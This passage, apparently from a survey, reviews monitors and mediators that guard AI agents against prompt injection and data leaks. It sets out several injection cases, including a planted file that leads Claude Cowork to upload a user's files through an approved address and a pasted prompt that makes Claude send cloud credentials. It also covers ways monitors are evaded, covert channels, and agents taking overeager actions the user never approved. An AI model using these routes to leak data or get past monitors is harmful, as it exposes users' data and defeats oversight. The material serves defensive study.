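Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1, and from 1.5% to zero with Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. A fixed set of attacks can no longer show much benefit from CaMeL for such a model, though the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks have worked on every leading model tested. These tests used no policies on data, so they measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

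The few attacks that still succeeded had one cause. In a team, one agent can put untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the second agent's planning model then treats the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any team of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, even if every member uses CaMeL correctly. They fixed it by giving each agent separate channels for instructions and data, with the interpreter keeping anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against this version, and its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 points lower than that of ordinary CaMeL.

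### Tether: trying a command before allowing it

Progent and CaMeL both rely on tools with known effects. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for agents that can run any shell command. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, avoid having to predict what a command will do. Tether runs it on a disposable copy and observes the effects:

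1. Tether places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes go into the layer.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these records into a sequence of simple actions, such as read, copy and upload.
4. The monitor checks the actions against its rules.
5. If the rules allow them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

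The network requests can't all wait until the command finishes, because a program may need a reply before it can continue. The proxy checks each request against the actions so far and forwards or drops it. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't recall a request the proxy has already forwarded.

The translation in step 3 depends on what a program has read. If a program has read one file and then writes to another, Tether treats this as a copy. If it has read several, Tether treats the result as a combination of them. If it has read none, Tether treats this as a plain write. When a program prints to the terminal, Tether records a read of every file the program has opened for reading, because the agent's model will receive the output. If the program sends data over the network, Tether treats this as an upload of those files.

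### Labels and how they spread

The rules in the researchers' policy use information-flow labels. Each file or network address has a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, from least to most restrictive) and an integrity label (Trusted or Untrusted). The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, written ⊔. This is the lowest label at least as restrictive as both. For example, combining a Sensitive, Trusted file with a Public, Untrusted one gives a Sensitive, Untrusted result.

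Tether's state has three parts:

S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩

T is the label of everything the agent's model has read so far. P records whether the agent has ordinary or administrator privileges. σ gives the label of each file and network address. For file contents, the main actions change the state as follows:

| Action | Change to the state |
|---|---|
| read(r) | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| write(r) | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
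| copy(a, b) | σ(b) becomes σ(a) ⊔ loc(b) |
| upload(r, host) | None |

Here loc(b) is the label of the folder that contains b. Reading a sensitive file raises T, since the model might repeat its contents later. Anything the agent then writes receives at least that label. Copying passes the label from one file to the other without raising T, because the contents never reach the model. An upload changes no labels, so if it needs to be stopped, a rule has to stop it beforehand.

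### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, but must not send it outside. The agent may upload harmless status reports to GitHub. At the start, the inventory is Sensitive, and T and all the other labels are Public. The rule for uploads, slightly simplified, is:

```
on upload(src, host)
if T ⊔ σ(src) ⊑ Public then allow else deny
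```

The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". The agent then tries three commands:

| Step | Action | Label of `report.txt` before the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload(`report.txt`, GitHub) | Public | Allow |
| 2 | copy(`servers.csv`, `report.txt`) | Public | Allow |
| 3 | upload(`report.txt`, GitHub) | Sensitive | Deny |

In step 1, T ⊔ σ(`report.txt`) is Public ⊔ Public, which is Public, so the rule allows the upload. Step 2 is a local copy, which no rule forbids, but it changes the label of `report.txt` to Sensitive ⊔ Public, which is Sensitive. Step 3 repeats the command from step 1, but the label is now too restrictive, so Tether refuses the upload.

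The result would be the same if the agent first copied the inventory through ten temporary files, because each copy keeps the label. The agent could still upload a different report that it had copied from a public template. If it had displayed the inventory on the terminal, however, T would have become Sensitive and the rule would block every later upload. No action in Tether lowers T, so an agent that works with sensitive files for a long time gradually loses access to the outside. The researchers say that a designer could add an action for lowering labels, but somebody would then have to decide when lowering them was safe.

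A rule applied to each request alone can't distinguish step 1 from step 3, so Cedar, a policy language with such rules, must allow both or refuse both. Dogwood, a monitor from Amazon Web Services, can search a log of earlier actions, but its rules have to spell out each chain of copies. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three ways and four copies, that is 120 patterns, none of which covers a chain of five copies.

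### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's rules and state changes in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that in any Tether policy, a rule that allows an action can't override one that denies it, a refused action leaves the labels unchanged, and, unlike in the Qubes policy, the order of the rules makes no difference.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy from their tests. One is that Secret data never leaves the local network, however many actions the agent takes and in whatever order. A language model helped write these proofs, but nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks every step.

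The proofs cover the simple actions, not the system calls that Tether translates into them. If the translation misses a copy, the file keeps too low a label, and the monitor can allow an upload that the policy forbids. To find such errors, the researchers generated random sequences of file operations, ran them in many ways and compared the results with the correct labels. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version and in none against the third, after two rounds of repairs.

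Proved rules therefore gave limited protection while the translation was faulty. Tether's trusted computing base includes the translation code and the host's Linux kernel. An error in the translation code has a definite cause that a programmer can fix, but the final result of zero comes from only ten tasks, each of which the agent could try up to 15 times.

### How Tether performed

The main tests used recordings of coding agents at work. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in realistic production systems. Some recordings contain only the assigned task, and others also contain a harmful side task. The researchers replayed the recordings to compare Tether with Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each action.

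| Monitor | Attacks blocked | False positives, MonitoringBenchHonest | False positives, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Tether had 74 false positives, meaning harmless recordings in which the monitor blocked something. In 50 of them the agent edited a protected system file that the task hadn't mentioned, and in 7 it contacted a server that the task hadn't named. The policy forbade these actions, so the fault lay in the policy or the task description. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the computer, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

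The 100% applies only to recordings in which Tether could follow every action. Sistla and colleagues excluded recordings that they couldn't replay completely or whose outside services they couldn't imitate. The other exclusions were of two kinds:

- **Harm that depends on meaning.** In 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of LinuxArena, a monitor would have to understand the content. An agent might make a damaging change to a program it has permission to edit, for instance. No formal rule about files and connections would catch this.
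- **Activity that Tether doesn't model.** A further 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't follow data through them.

Blocking the second kind would be safe, but many ordinary programming tasks need a database or a server running in the background. A user would have to approve these tasks or do without the agent's help.

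The false-positive rates may also be lower than a new user would see, because the researchers repeatedly ran the policy on recordings from the benchmarks and adjusted rules that blocked too much. They did not, however, use information about the harmful side tasks to set the labels and lists for each task.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 agent runs contained an attack, Tether, with its overall false-positive rate of 4.7%, would block that run and about 47 harmless ones, so only about one in 48 blocked runs would contain an attack.

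### What no such monitor can enforce

Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor of this type, which watches a single run and can only halt it, can enforce only safety properties, however well it is designed. A safety property is a requirement that some bad event never happens, such as "The agent never uploads a Sensitive file". A violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it, so the monitor can halt the run just before.

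"The agent eventually answers every customer" is not a safety property. An answer might still come however long a customer has waited, so there is no moment at which the run has definitely failed. Halting the agent would only ensure that the answer never came. Tether refuses individual actions and lets the agent continue, but Sistla and colleagues say that it too can enforce only safety properties. Fixed rules can therefore stop an agent from doing particular things but can't ensure that it does its job.

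Another difficulty is that secrecy can't be judged from one run. Suppose an agent reads a patient's test result and then sends a stranger the word "yes". This reveals the result if the agent would have sent "no" for a different one, but not if it would have sent "yes" regardless. The monitor has only the run that took place, so to be safe it must treat anything the agent sends after reading the result as possibly dependent on it.

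Tether consistently over-approximates how data flows. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes an unrelated sentence to `b.txt`, Tether gives `b.txt` the label of `a.txt`. The system calls show that both events happened, but in general they don't show which data influenced which. A less cautious monitor would block fewer harmless actions but could miss real leaks.

### What counts as a leak?

Noninterference, a strict definition of secrecy, requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on private data. Dongol argues that this is too strong for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, so it would violate noninterference by doing what the user asked.

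Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs with different private user data in which the attacker sends the same messages but can see a difference in what comes back. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, for every leak it has, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two sets of private data, though the attacker may send the reference agent different messages.

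Under this definition, the assistant may reveal the user's calendar to someone who sends an injected instruction, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed it too. It must not reveal a password reset code, because a meeting request would not have revealed that.

Dongol developed the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, and used Claude Code to help write the proofs. The main result concerns a "fence", a rule that withdraws tools from an agent. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The proof covers every model, provided that each injection is a single tool call, the private data and the monitor's replies do not affect when the model follows an injection, and the attacker cannot observe timing.

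Dongol also proved results for 25 small example agents, including these:

| Monitor's rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before the agent reads untrusted text | Secure |
| Withdraw it afterwards | Leaks |
| Ask the user to approve the next use of the sending tool | Leaks |
| Ask the user to approve the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can observe timing |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before reading untrusted text | Secure |
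| Allow one message, which the plan sends afterwards | Leaks |
| Mark untrusted text and rely on the model not to obey it | Leaks |
| Use CaMeL-style labels to stop private data leaving | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |

Approving the tool but not the message leaves the same weakness as the Qubes prompt for copying files, which doesn't cover their contents.

The label-checking monitor in that example is secure, but it also refuses the honest reply the user wanted. Labels can also miss a leak. In another example, the agent's plan sends either 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer about the user's private notes. Both numbers are public, so the label check allows them, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the conditions behind them. Dongol expects this mode to close the gap but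 hasn't yet proved that it does.

These theorems apply only to agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. They don't cover the ordinary agent loop, which has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. A monitor can also satisfy the definition by refusing everything, so a designer must test usefulness separately.

A second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), applies the same comparison to an agent's actions. An attacker must not be able to cause any sequence of actions that the reference agent couldn't also produce from the same trusted inputs. The fence theorem extends to this property. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If text in the invoice makes the agent send a second payment or delete the email, it fails the test, because the reference agent would never do either.

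If the text instead tells the agent to pay Mallory, the agent passes, because the reference agent would also have paid Mallory if the invoice had named Mallory as the payee. Under the definition, the fault lies in the plan, which is to pay whoever the invoice names. A rule to prevent the payment would need information from another source, such as a list of approved suppliers.

### Checking a decision against outside facts

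Arunkumar and colleagues built a monitor that uses outside information of this kind for agents that schedule maintenance for industrial machines. An agent might report that a healthy machine has only three cycles of use left. If the data comes from an approved source and goes to an approved tool, rules about permissions and origins would allow the call, even though it would lead to an expensive and unnecessary repair.

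The monitor ConfGuard relies on two rules: a machine's remaining life doesn't increase without repair, and it falls by no more than one cycle for each cycle of use. If a new estimate of remaining life departs too far from the machine's recent history, ConfGuard passes the case to a person. In tests on a standard set of engine data, it reduced a measure of how far a hidden attacker could affect healthy machines from 0.529 to 0.046. It also sent 2.7% of attack-free readings to a person.

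ConfGuard doesn't detect changes to other parts of the work order that leave its urgency the same. Its rule works because machines age in a regular way that doesn't depend on anything an attacker writes. A list of approved suppliers would be a similar check on Bob's invoice, but a system deciding whether a customer deserves a refund usually has no fact independent of the attacker's text to check against.

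## What harm can pass through a mediator that works as designed?

A mediator can apply every rule correctly and still let an agent send private files to an approved address, give bad advice or write insecure code. It can also reveal information by refusing a request, or allow a series of individually harmless steps that together do harm. Tighter rules help most when the harm can be detected from where the data goes or the order of the agent's actions, and least when it depends on what a text or program means.

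### An approved address and a stranger's account

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can contact only the internet addresses on an approved list. The list has to include `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's own service. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported in January that the security company Prompt Armor had found a way to steal files through this address. Anthropic describes the attack as follows:

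1. A malicious file gets into the folder that the user shares with Cowork. It contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. Claude uploads those files to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy that checks outgoing traffic finds an approved address and lets the upload through.

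The files ended up in the attacker's account, although the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic had regarded the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating such a list as a "capability grant", because approving an address also approves every function available there, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account. In 2011, Rutkowska had warned Qubes users of a similar problem, in which a compromised qube with access to a mail server can email stolen files.

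To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy reads requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so an upload with the attacker's key fails. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

A tighter rule worked, but it covers only one service. Someone has to study every other address on the list in the same way, and the rule needs a proxy that can read requests as well as their destination. Anthropic also notes that its hypervisor and other established components had been dependable, while a proxy it had written itself failed.

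### A prompt that the user pasted

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt and asking them to run it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 repeats, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

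Anthropic's safeguards in the model are meant to detect actions that the user didn't intend. Here the user had entered the instruction, so the safeguards had nothing to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed it too. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the loss, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach. Neither measure depends on the user's intent. The 24 successes all came from one carefully written prompt, so they don't show how often other prompts would work.

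Anthropic groups the two cases together because in both the data left "through a permitted path". The exercise supports using a mediator, because a simple list of approved addresses would have blocked the upload. In the Cowork case, however, such a list was in force and the data still left. If the pasted prompt had sent the credentials to an attacker's account at an approved address, the list would not have stopped it, but a block on reading the file would have.

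Anthropic also says that safeguards in the model could not have helped in either case. This is less convincing for Cowork, where the instructions came from a file, because training against indirect prompt injection is meant to make models resist such instructions.

### Wrong answers and insecure code

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes two ways an untrusted program can harm its user even if it can access only what it should. It can leak the data the user gives it, or it can do its job badly. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work, short of certifying the program. Bad work leaves evidence in the output, whereas a leak usually leaves none, but the evidence helps only if somebody notices the error in time.

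*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how many attacks remain possible when the rules are detailed. In its system, as in Progent, a language model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it. The test assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in realistic software, it ruled out 65% of 212 attacks when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the policies.

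Of the attacks that remained, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning. In one Toolathlon task, for example, the agent summarizes interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The accurate summary and the false one both require permission to write the same file.

On Toolathlon, attacks of this kind make up about 63 of the 212, or 30%. This is a worst case, because the researchers assumed that the attacker could deceive any language model that checked the content. The AgentDojo figure includes many trivial attacks. More than a third of the successful attacks there aimed only to make the agent output a certain sentence, which takes no tool call.

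In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with simpler rules. They wrote five general rules, such as requiring approval before a deletion or payment, and applied them to 571 recordings of agents in a benchmark called R-Judge. The rules flagged 24% of the unsafe recordings and 16% of the safe ones, so they barely separated the two. Most of the unsafe recordings involved harms such as misinformation, unsafe advice or a breach of privacy, which left no sign in the sequence of actions.

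Insecure code is a common example. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The tasks asked for working code without mentioning security, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Each agent's code worked in at least 73.6% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. Every agent therefore wrote working but insecure code in at least 48% of the tasks. The results might be better if users asked for secure code. An access rule would not improve them, because the agent's job was to write the code files.

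Code can also do harm later, when someone runs it with more permissions than the agent had. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested eight attacks in which a coding agent leaves a file in a project for the developer to run. A sandbox around the agent's commands stopped 18 other attacks but none of these, because the developer ran the files outside the sandbox.

Tighter rules can catch some of these files. A mediator can hold for review any change to a file that can start programs automatically, such as a code editor's task list. In a separate set of ten attacks, the paper's monitor blocked seven and held three for review, one of them a change to an editor's tasks. The same approach doesn't work for a subtle flaw in an ordinary program file, since the developer asked for the program and intends to run it. A backdoored program in a qube can do harm in the same way, because the user chose to rely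 on it.

### Covert channels

Lampson's confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program on confidential data so that it can't pass the data to anyone except the person who called it. This is a stricter demand than confinement in the sense that Hempel and colleagues use, which requires only that an agent's effects leave through the mediator. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

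- **Storage.** The program writes the data to a file that its owner can read later. Even permission to read a file can be enough. If the system prevents others from writing to a file while someone is reading it, the program can signal by opening and closing it.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program has to produce some output, such as a bill for its work, and can encode data in the amount.
- **Covert channels.** The program uses an effect that nobody intended to carry information. It can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, for instance, while another program on the same computer measures the changes in speed.

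Forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system, would prevent all these leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. He suggested that the customer calculate the bill and the program's owner accept or reject it. The operating system could control covert channels by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. This may use a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can tolerate a small leak might prefer to limit how much information each channel can carry.

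If a channel can take N distinguishable values, each use can leak at most log₂ N bits. A bill between $100.00 and $109.99 can take 1,000 values, so it can carry about 10 bits, and 13 bills are enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. Rounding every bill down to a whole dollar leaves ten values, or about 3.3 bits per bill, which slows the leak but doesn't stop it, since 39 bills can still carry the whole key.

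An agent that writes emails can hide far more data than this in its choice of words. Many designs for controlling agents leave covert channels aside. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for code that agents run, puts side channels out of scope. Tiffany and colleagues accept that a compromised agent could signal through the timing or order of permitted calls.

### When a refusal gives something away

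A mediator can leak information by refusing a request. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent under prompt injection that asks to read a protected file. The mediator refuses because the agent lacks permission. A missing file would have produced a different error, so the agent now knows that the file exists and can email this fact to the attacker.

The email contains nothing from the file, so a monitor that only tracks labels on data would let it through. One such fact may matter little, but an agent that tries many names can learn which files or accounts a company has and how it protects them.

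Chinaei's proposed monitor, ARM, records refusals as well as successful calls. It keeps a graph that links each tool call to the data the call used and returned. After a refusal, it also links the refused request to the agent's next call. ARM blocks any call that it can trace back to a refusal through the graph. It makes all its decisions by fixed rules, written in about 910 lines of Python, and each decision takes less than a millisecond.

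ARM stopped all three attacks in Chinaei's test, while a simpler monitor, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, stopped none. But Chinaei built the attacks by hand to show the differences between the two monitors, and did not measure how often ARM blocks harmless work. ARM's link between a refusal and the next call is a guess, because nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the model. ARM can therefore block an unrelated call, or miss an agent that waits before using what it learned from the refusal.

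A simpler remedy is to give the same answer in both cases, as qubes-mcp does when it reports a hidden qube as "not found". But an honest agent benefits from a clear refusal. When Sapien refuses a request, it returns the condition that the request failed and the code for that condition. In the Toolathlon tests, the agent recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. The same explanation would show a compromised agent what the mediator checks.

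### Harmless steps that add up

A $100 limit on each refund does not prevent fifty refunds of $99 unless another rule limits the running total. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives a simple example of a rule with memory, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows both actions and moves permanently to one that forbids sending when the program first reads a file. This stops any leak that consists of a read followed by a message, but it also stops messages that have nothing to do with the file. Label tracking, as in Tether, is a more precise version of the same idea.

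Kekatos and colleagues show why memory matters with two recordings of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless recording, the payee is a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attack, the payee's account number appears only in an email. No check on the payment alone can distinguish the two, but this rule can:

```
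transfer(p) is allowed only if known_payee(p) was true earlier
```

`known_payee(p)` means that payee p appeared in the account's records. A rule that flagged every payment raised a false alarm in 11 of 25 harmless recordings and detected 79% of successful attacks. When the rule also used the record of past payees, false alarms fell to six and detection fell to 70%.

An attacker can also tamper with the rule's record of known payees. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, the attacker became a known payee in 94% of the recordings that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to count a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. The planted line no longer worked, and detection stayed the same. They tested this on recordings rather than live agents, and an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat it.

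Sapien's policies also have memory. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and amount from that list. Tiffany and colleagues compared these policies with a plain list of permitted tools for each task:

| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
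|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools the task needs. Some of Sapien's advantage comes from stricter conditions on single calls, so the table doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. Sapien also increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

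Memory can't help with every combination. *Sandlock* points out that a fixed sandbox can't separate a dangerous set of powers if a legitimate step needs all of them, and proposes tightening the rules while the agent works. That helps only if the agent needs the powers at different times. Each Sapien policy also covers only one task, so it would not connect a file the agent reads in one task with a message it sends in the next.

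### Limiting the damage

Defenders of mediators reply that a mediator doesn't have to recognise every harm if it limits the damage. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better models have reduced the likelihood, and the environment can cap the damage. If a mediator allows at most 20 refunds a day of up to $100 each, the company can lose no more than $2,000 a day through refunds, whether the cause is prompt injection, poor judgement or a dishonest customer.

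Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes a design on this principle for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Instead of trying to make each decision smarter, it gives the agent fewer powers, so that there is less to judge. Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers each night:

1. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team.
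2. When the agent requests the report, the mediator holds back the response and closes access to the processor and the support desk. It releases the report only after every part of the system has confirmed the change.
3. A ledger entry contains injected text that tells the agent to send the full account history to the support desk. The agent tries, and the mediator refuses.
4. The agent posts its summary, which has fields for a status and some totals but no free text.

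Silverlock calls this one-way loss of powers the Trust Ratchet. Neither the agent nor a person can restore a lost power during the task. Data can still escape if an attacker controls an approved destination, if the summary's format allows too much information, or if some route bypasses the mediator. The totals in the summary could also be wrong.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, objects that limiting how much information leaks does not always limit the harm. A capable agent can pick out the most damaging part of a record to leak, which an ordinary program would not normally do. A single bit may reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. Even the status field in Silverlock's summary could carry one bit to a recipient who knew what it meant.

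Schroeder de Witt argues that a small leak guarantees small harm only if the sender does not choose strategically what to leak, or the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of which fact matters, or the channel carries too little to convey the most harmful fact. The argument is theoretical, but prompt injection could make the second condition fail, because the attacker can tell the agent which fact to send and how to send it.

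The reply is therefore strongest for losses that add up, such as refunds, and weaker when one disclosure or one insecure program can do most of the harm. The cap can also rise over time. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

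## Who should decide the cases the rules do not cover?

When the rules do not cover an action, a mediator can refuse it, pass it to a person, or let a trained model decide within limits set by fixed rules. Trained models can also monitor everything the agent does and raise an alarm, even about actions the rules allow. In tests so far, strict refusal blocks about half of an agent's legitimate work, and people approve nearly every request they see. A trained model with limited power does better on both counts, but attackers can sometimes persuade it.

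Suppose a coding agent is setting up a project and finds an instruction in an online guide to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a set of changes. Many projects need such a hook, but an attacker could have written the guide so that the hook later steals the user's keys. No rule lists the guide as a trusted source, and installing a malicious hook looks the same as installing a legitimate one.

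### Refusing whatever the rules don't allow

Refusing every action the rules do not cover takes no judgement, so there is no judge for an attacker to deceive. If the designer forgets a rule, users face an inconvenience rather than a leak. Qrexec refuses any call that no rule matches. *FAVA* (2026) uses a language model to extract what an action means and a solver to decide whether to permit it. It also blocks an action if its risk remains unclear, and across four datasets it allowed only 57.7% of harmless actions.

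Hempel and colleagues tested how many tasks an agent could complete when their monitor, Kairos, was set to refuse everything its policy couldn't approve. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 42.7% of its ordinary tasks under this strict setting, compared with 82.7% with no defence.

A more detailed policy would refuse fewer actions, but many rules are hard to write in an enforceable form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human checks showed that this figure was too high. "Never commit secrets", for instance, depends on what a file contains, and permission patterns do not cover file contents.

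*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that repeated false denials may also lead users to disable a guardrail or grant broader permissions. Strict refusal therefore suits narrow, predictable jobs, such as Silverlock's nightly comparison of accounts, better than open-ended ones.

### Asking a person

The user knows what they wanted and can investigate before answering, for example by reading the hook. The qrexec "ask" rule relies on this, but a Qubes user copies files between qubes only occasionally, while a coding agent may need dozens of approvals in an afternoon.

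Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so high approval rates don't prove carelessness. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

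The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer protecting a company database might be more careful. People also did better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance.

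Compared with the rule-setters, the people who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions, and the model blocked 14.5 points more. The difference between the people and the model may be due to chance, but these participants did no worse than the model, perhaps because they had little time to tire over 18 prompts.

Asking users for approval less often can reduce their fatigue. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because most commands could run inside it without approval. Even someone who prefers human judgement therefore has a reason to want a fixed boundary around the agent.

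Another option is to ask users about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, a plan can't cover everything, and an injected instruction may arrive after the user has approved the plan.

Tired users also weaken the rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

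### Letting a trained model review each action

Anthropic responded to this fatigue with auto mode, the reviewing model that Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. Anthropic made it the default for several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps:

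1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, edits to files within the project, and certain actions that the user has approved in advance.
2. For everything else, a model gives a quick yes-or-no answer. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model examines the action again, this time reasoning at length, and makes the final decision.

The agent receives the reviewer's reason for blocking an action and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

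The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue, for example, that the user had already agreed. The reviewer also doesn't receive web pages, files or other tool results, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate detector scans these results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. If errors are independent, a session of 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. These blocks would be a serious nuisance if each one ended the session, but the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

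Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help in a way the user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The quick check alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It might take "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The reviewer faces much the same difficulty as someone writing fixed rules, because users seldom say what they would accept.

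*Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's own message contained the instruction to make the call. Such a reviewer offers little protection when a user pastes in a malicious prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode did much better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Requiring the tired testers' approval as well would have added almost nothing, because they refused only six of the commands that auto mode would have allowed. The total blocked would have risen to 943.

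Outside tests have been less favourable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts for tasks in running and maintaining software. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the permitted targets, the possible damage or the risk unclear. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which auto mode missed up to 81% of dangerous actions, and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Deliberately ambiguous tasks are harder than ordinary work, so the 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, and the difference shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of cases.

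Anthropic itself advises users to go on reviewing high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can study a learned defence and keep changing the attack until it works. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark, but that 5–6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

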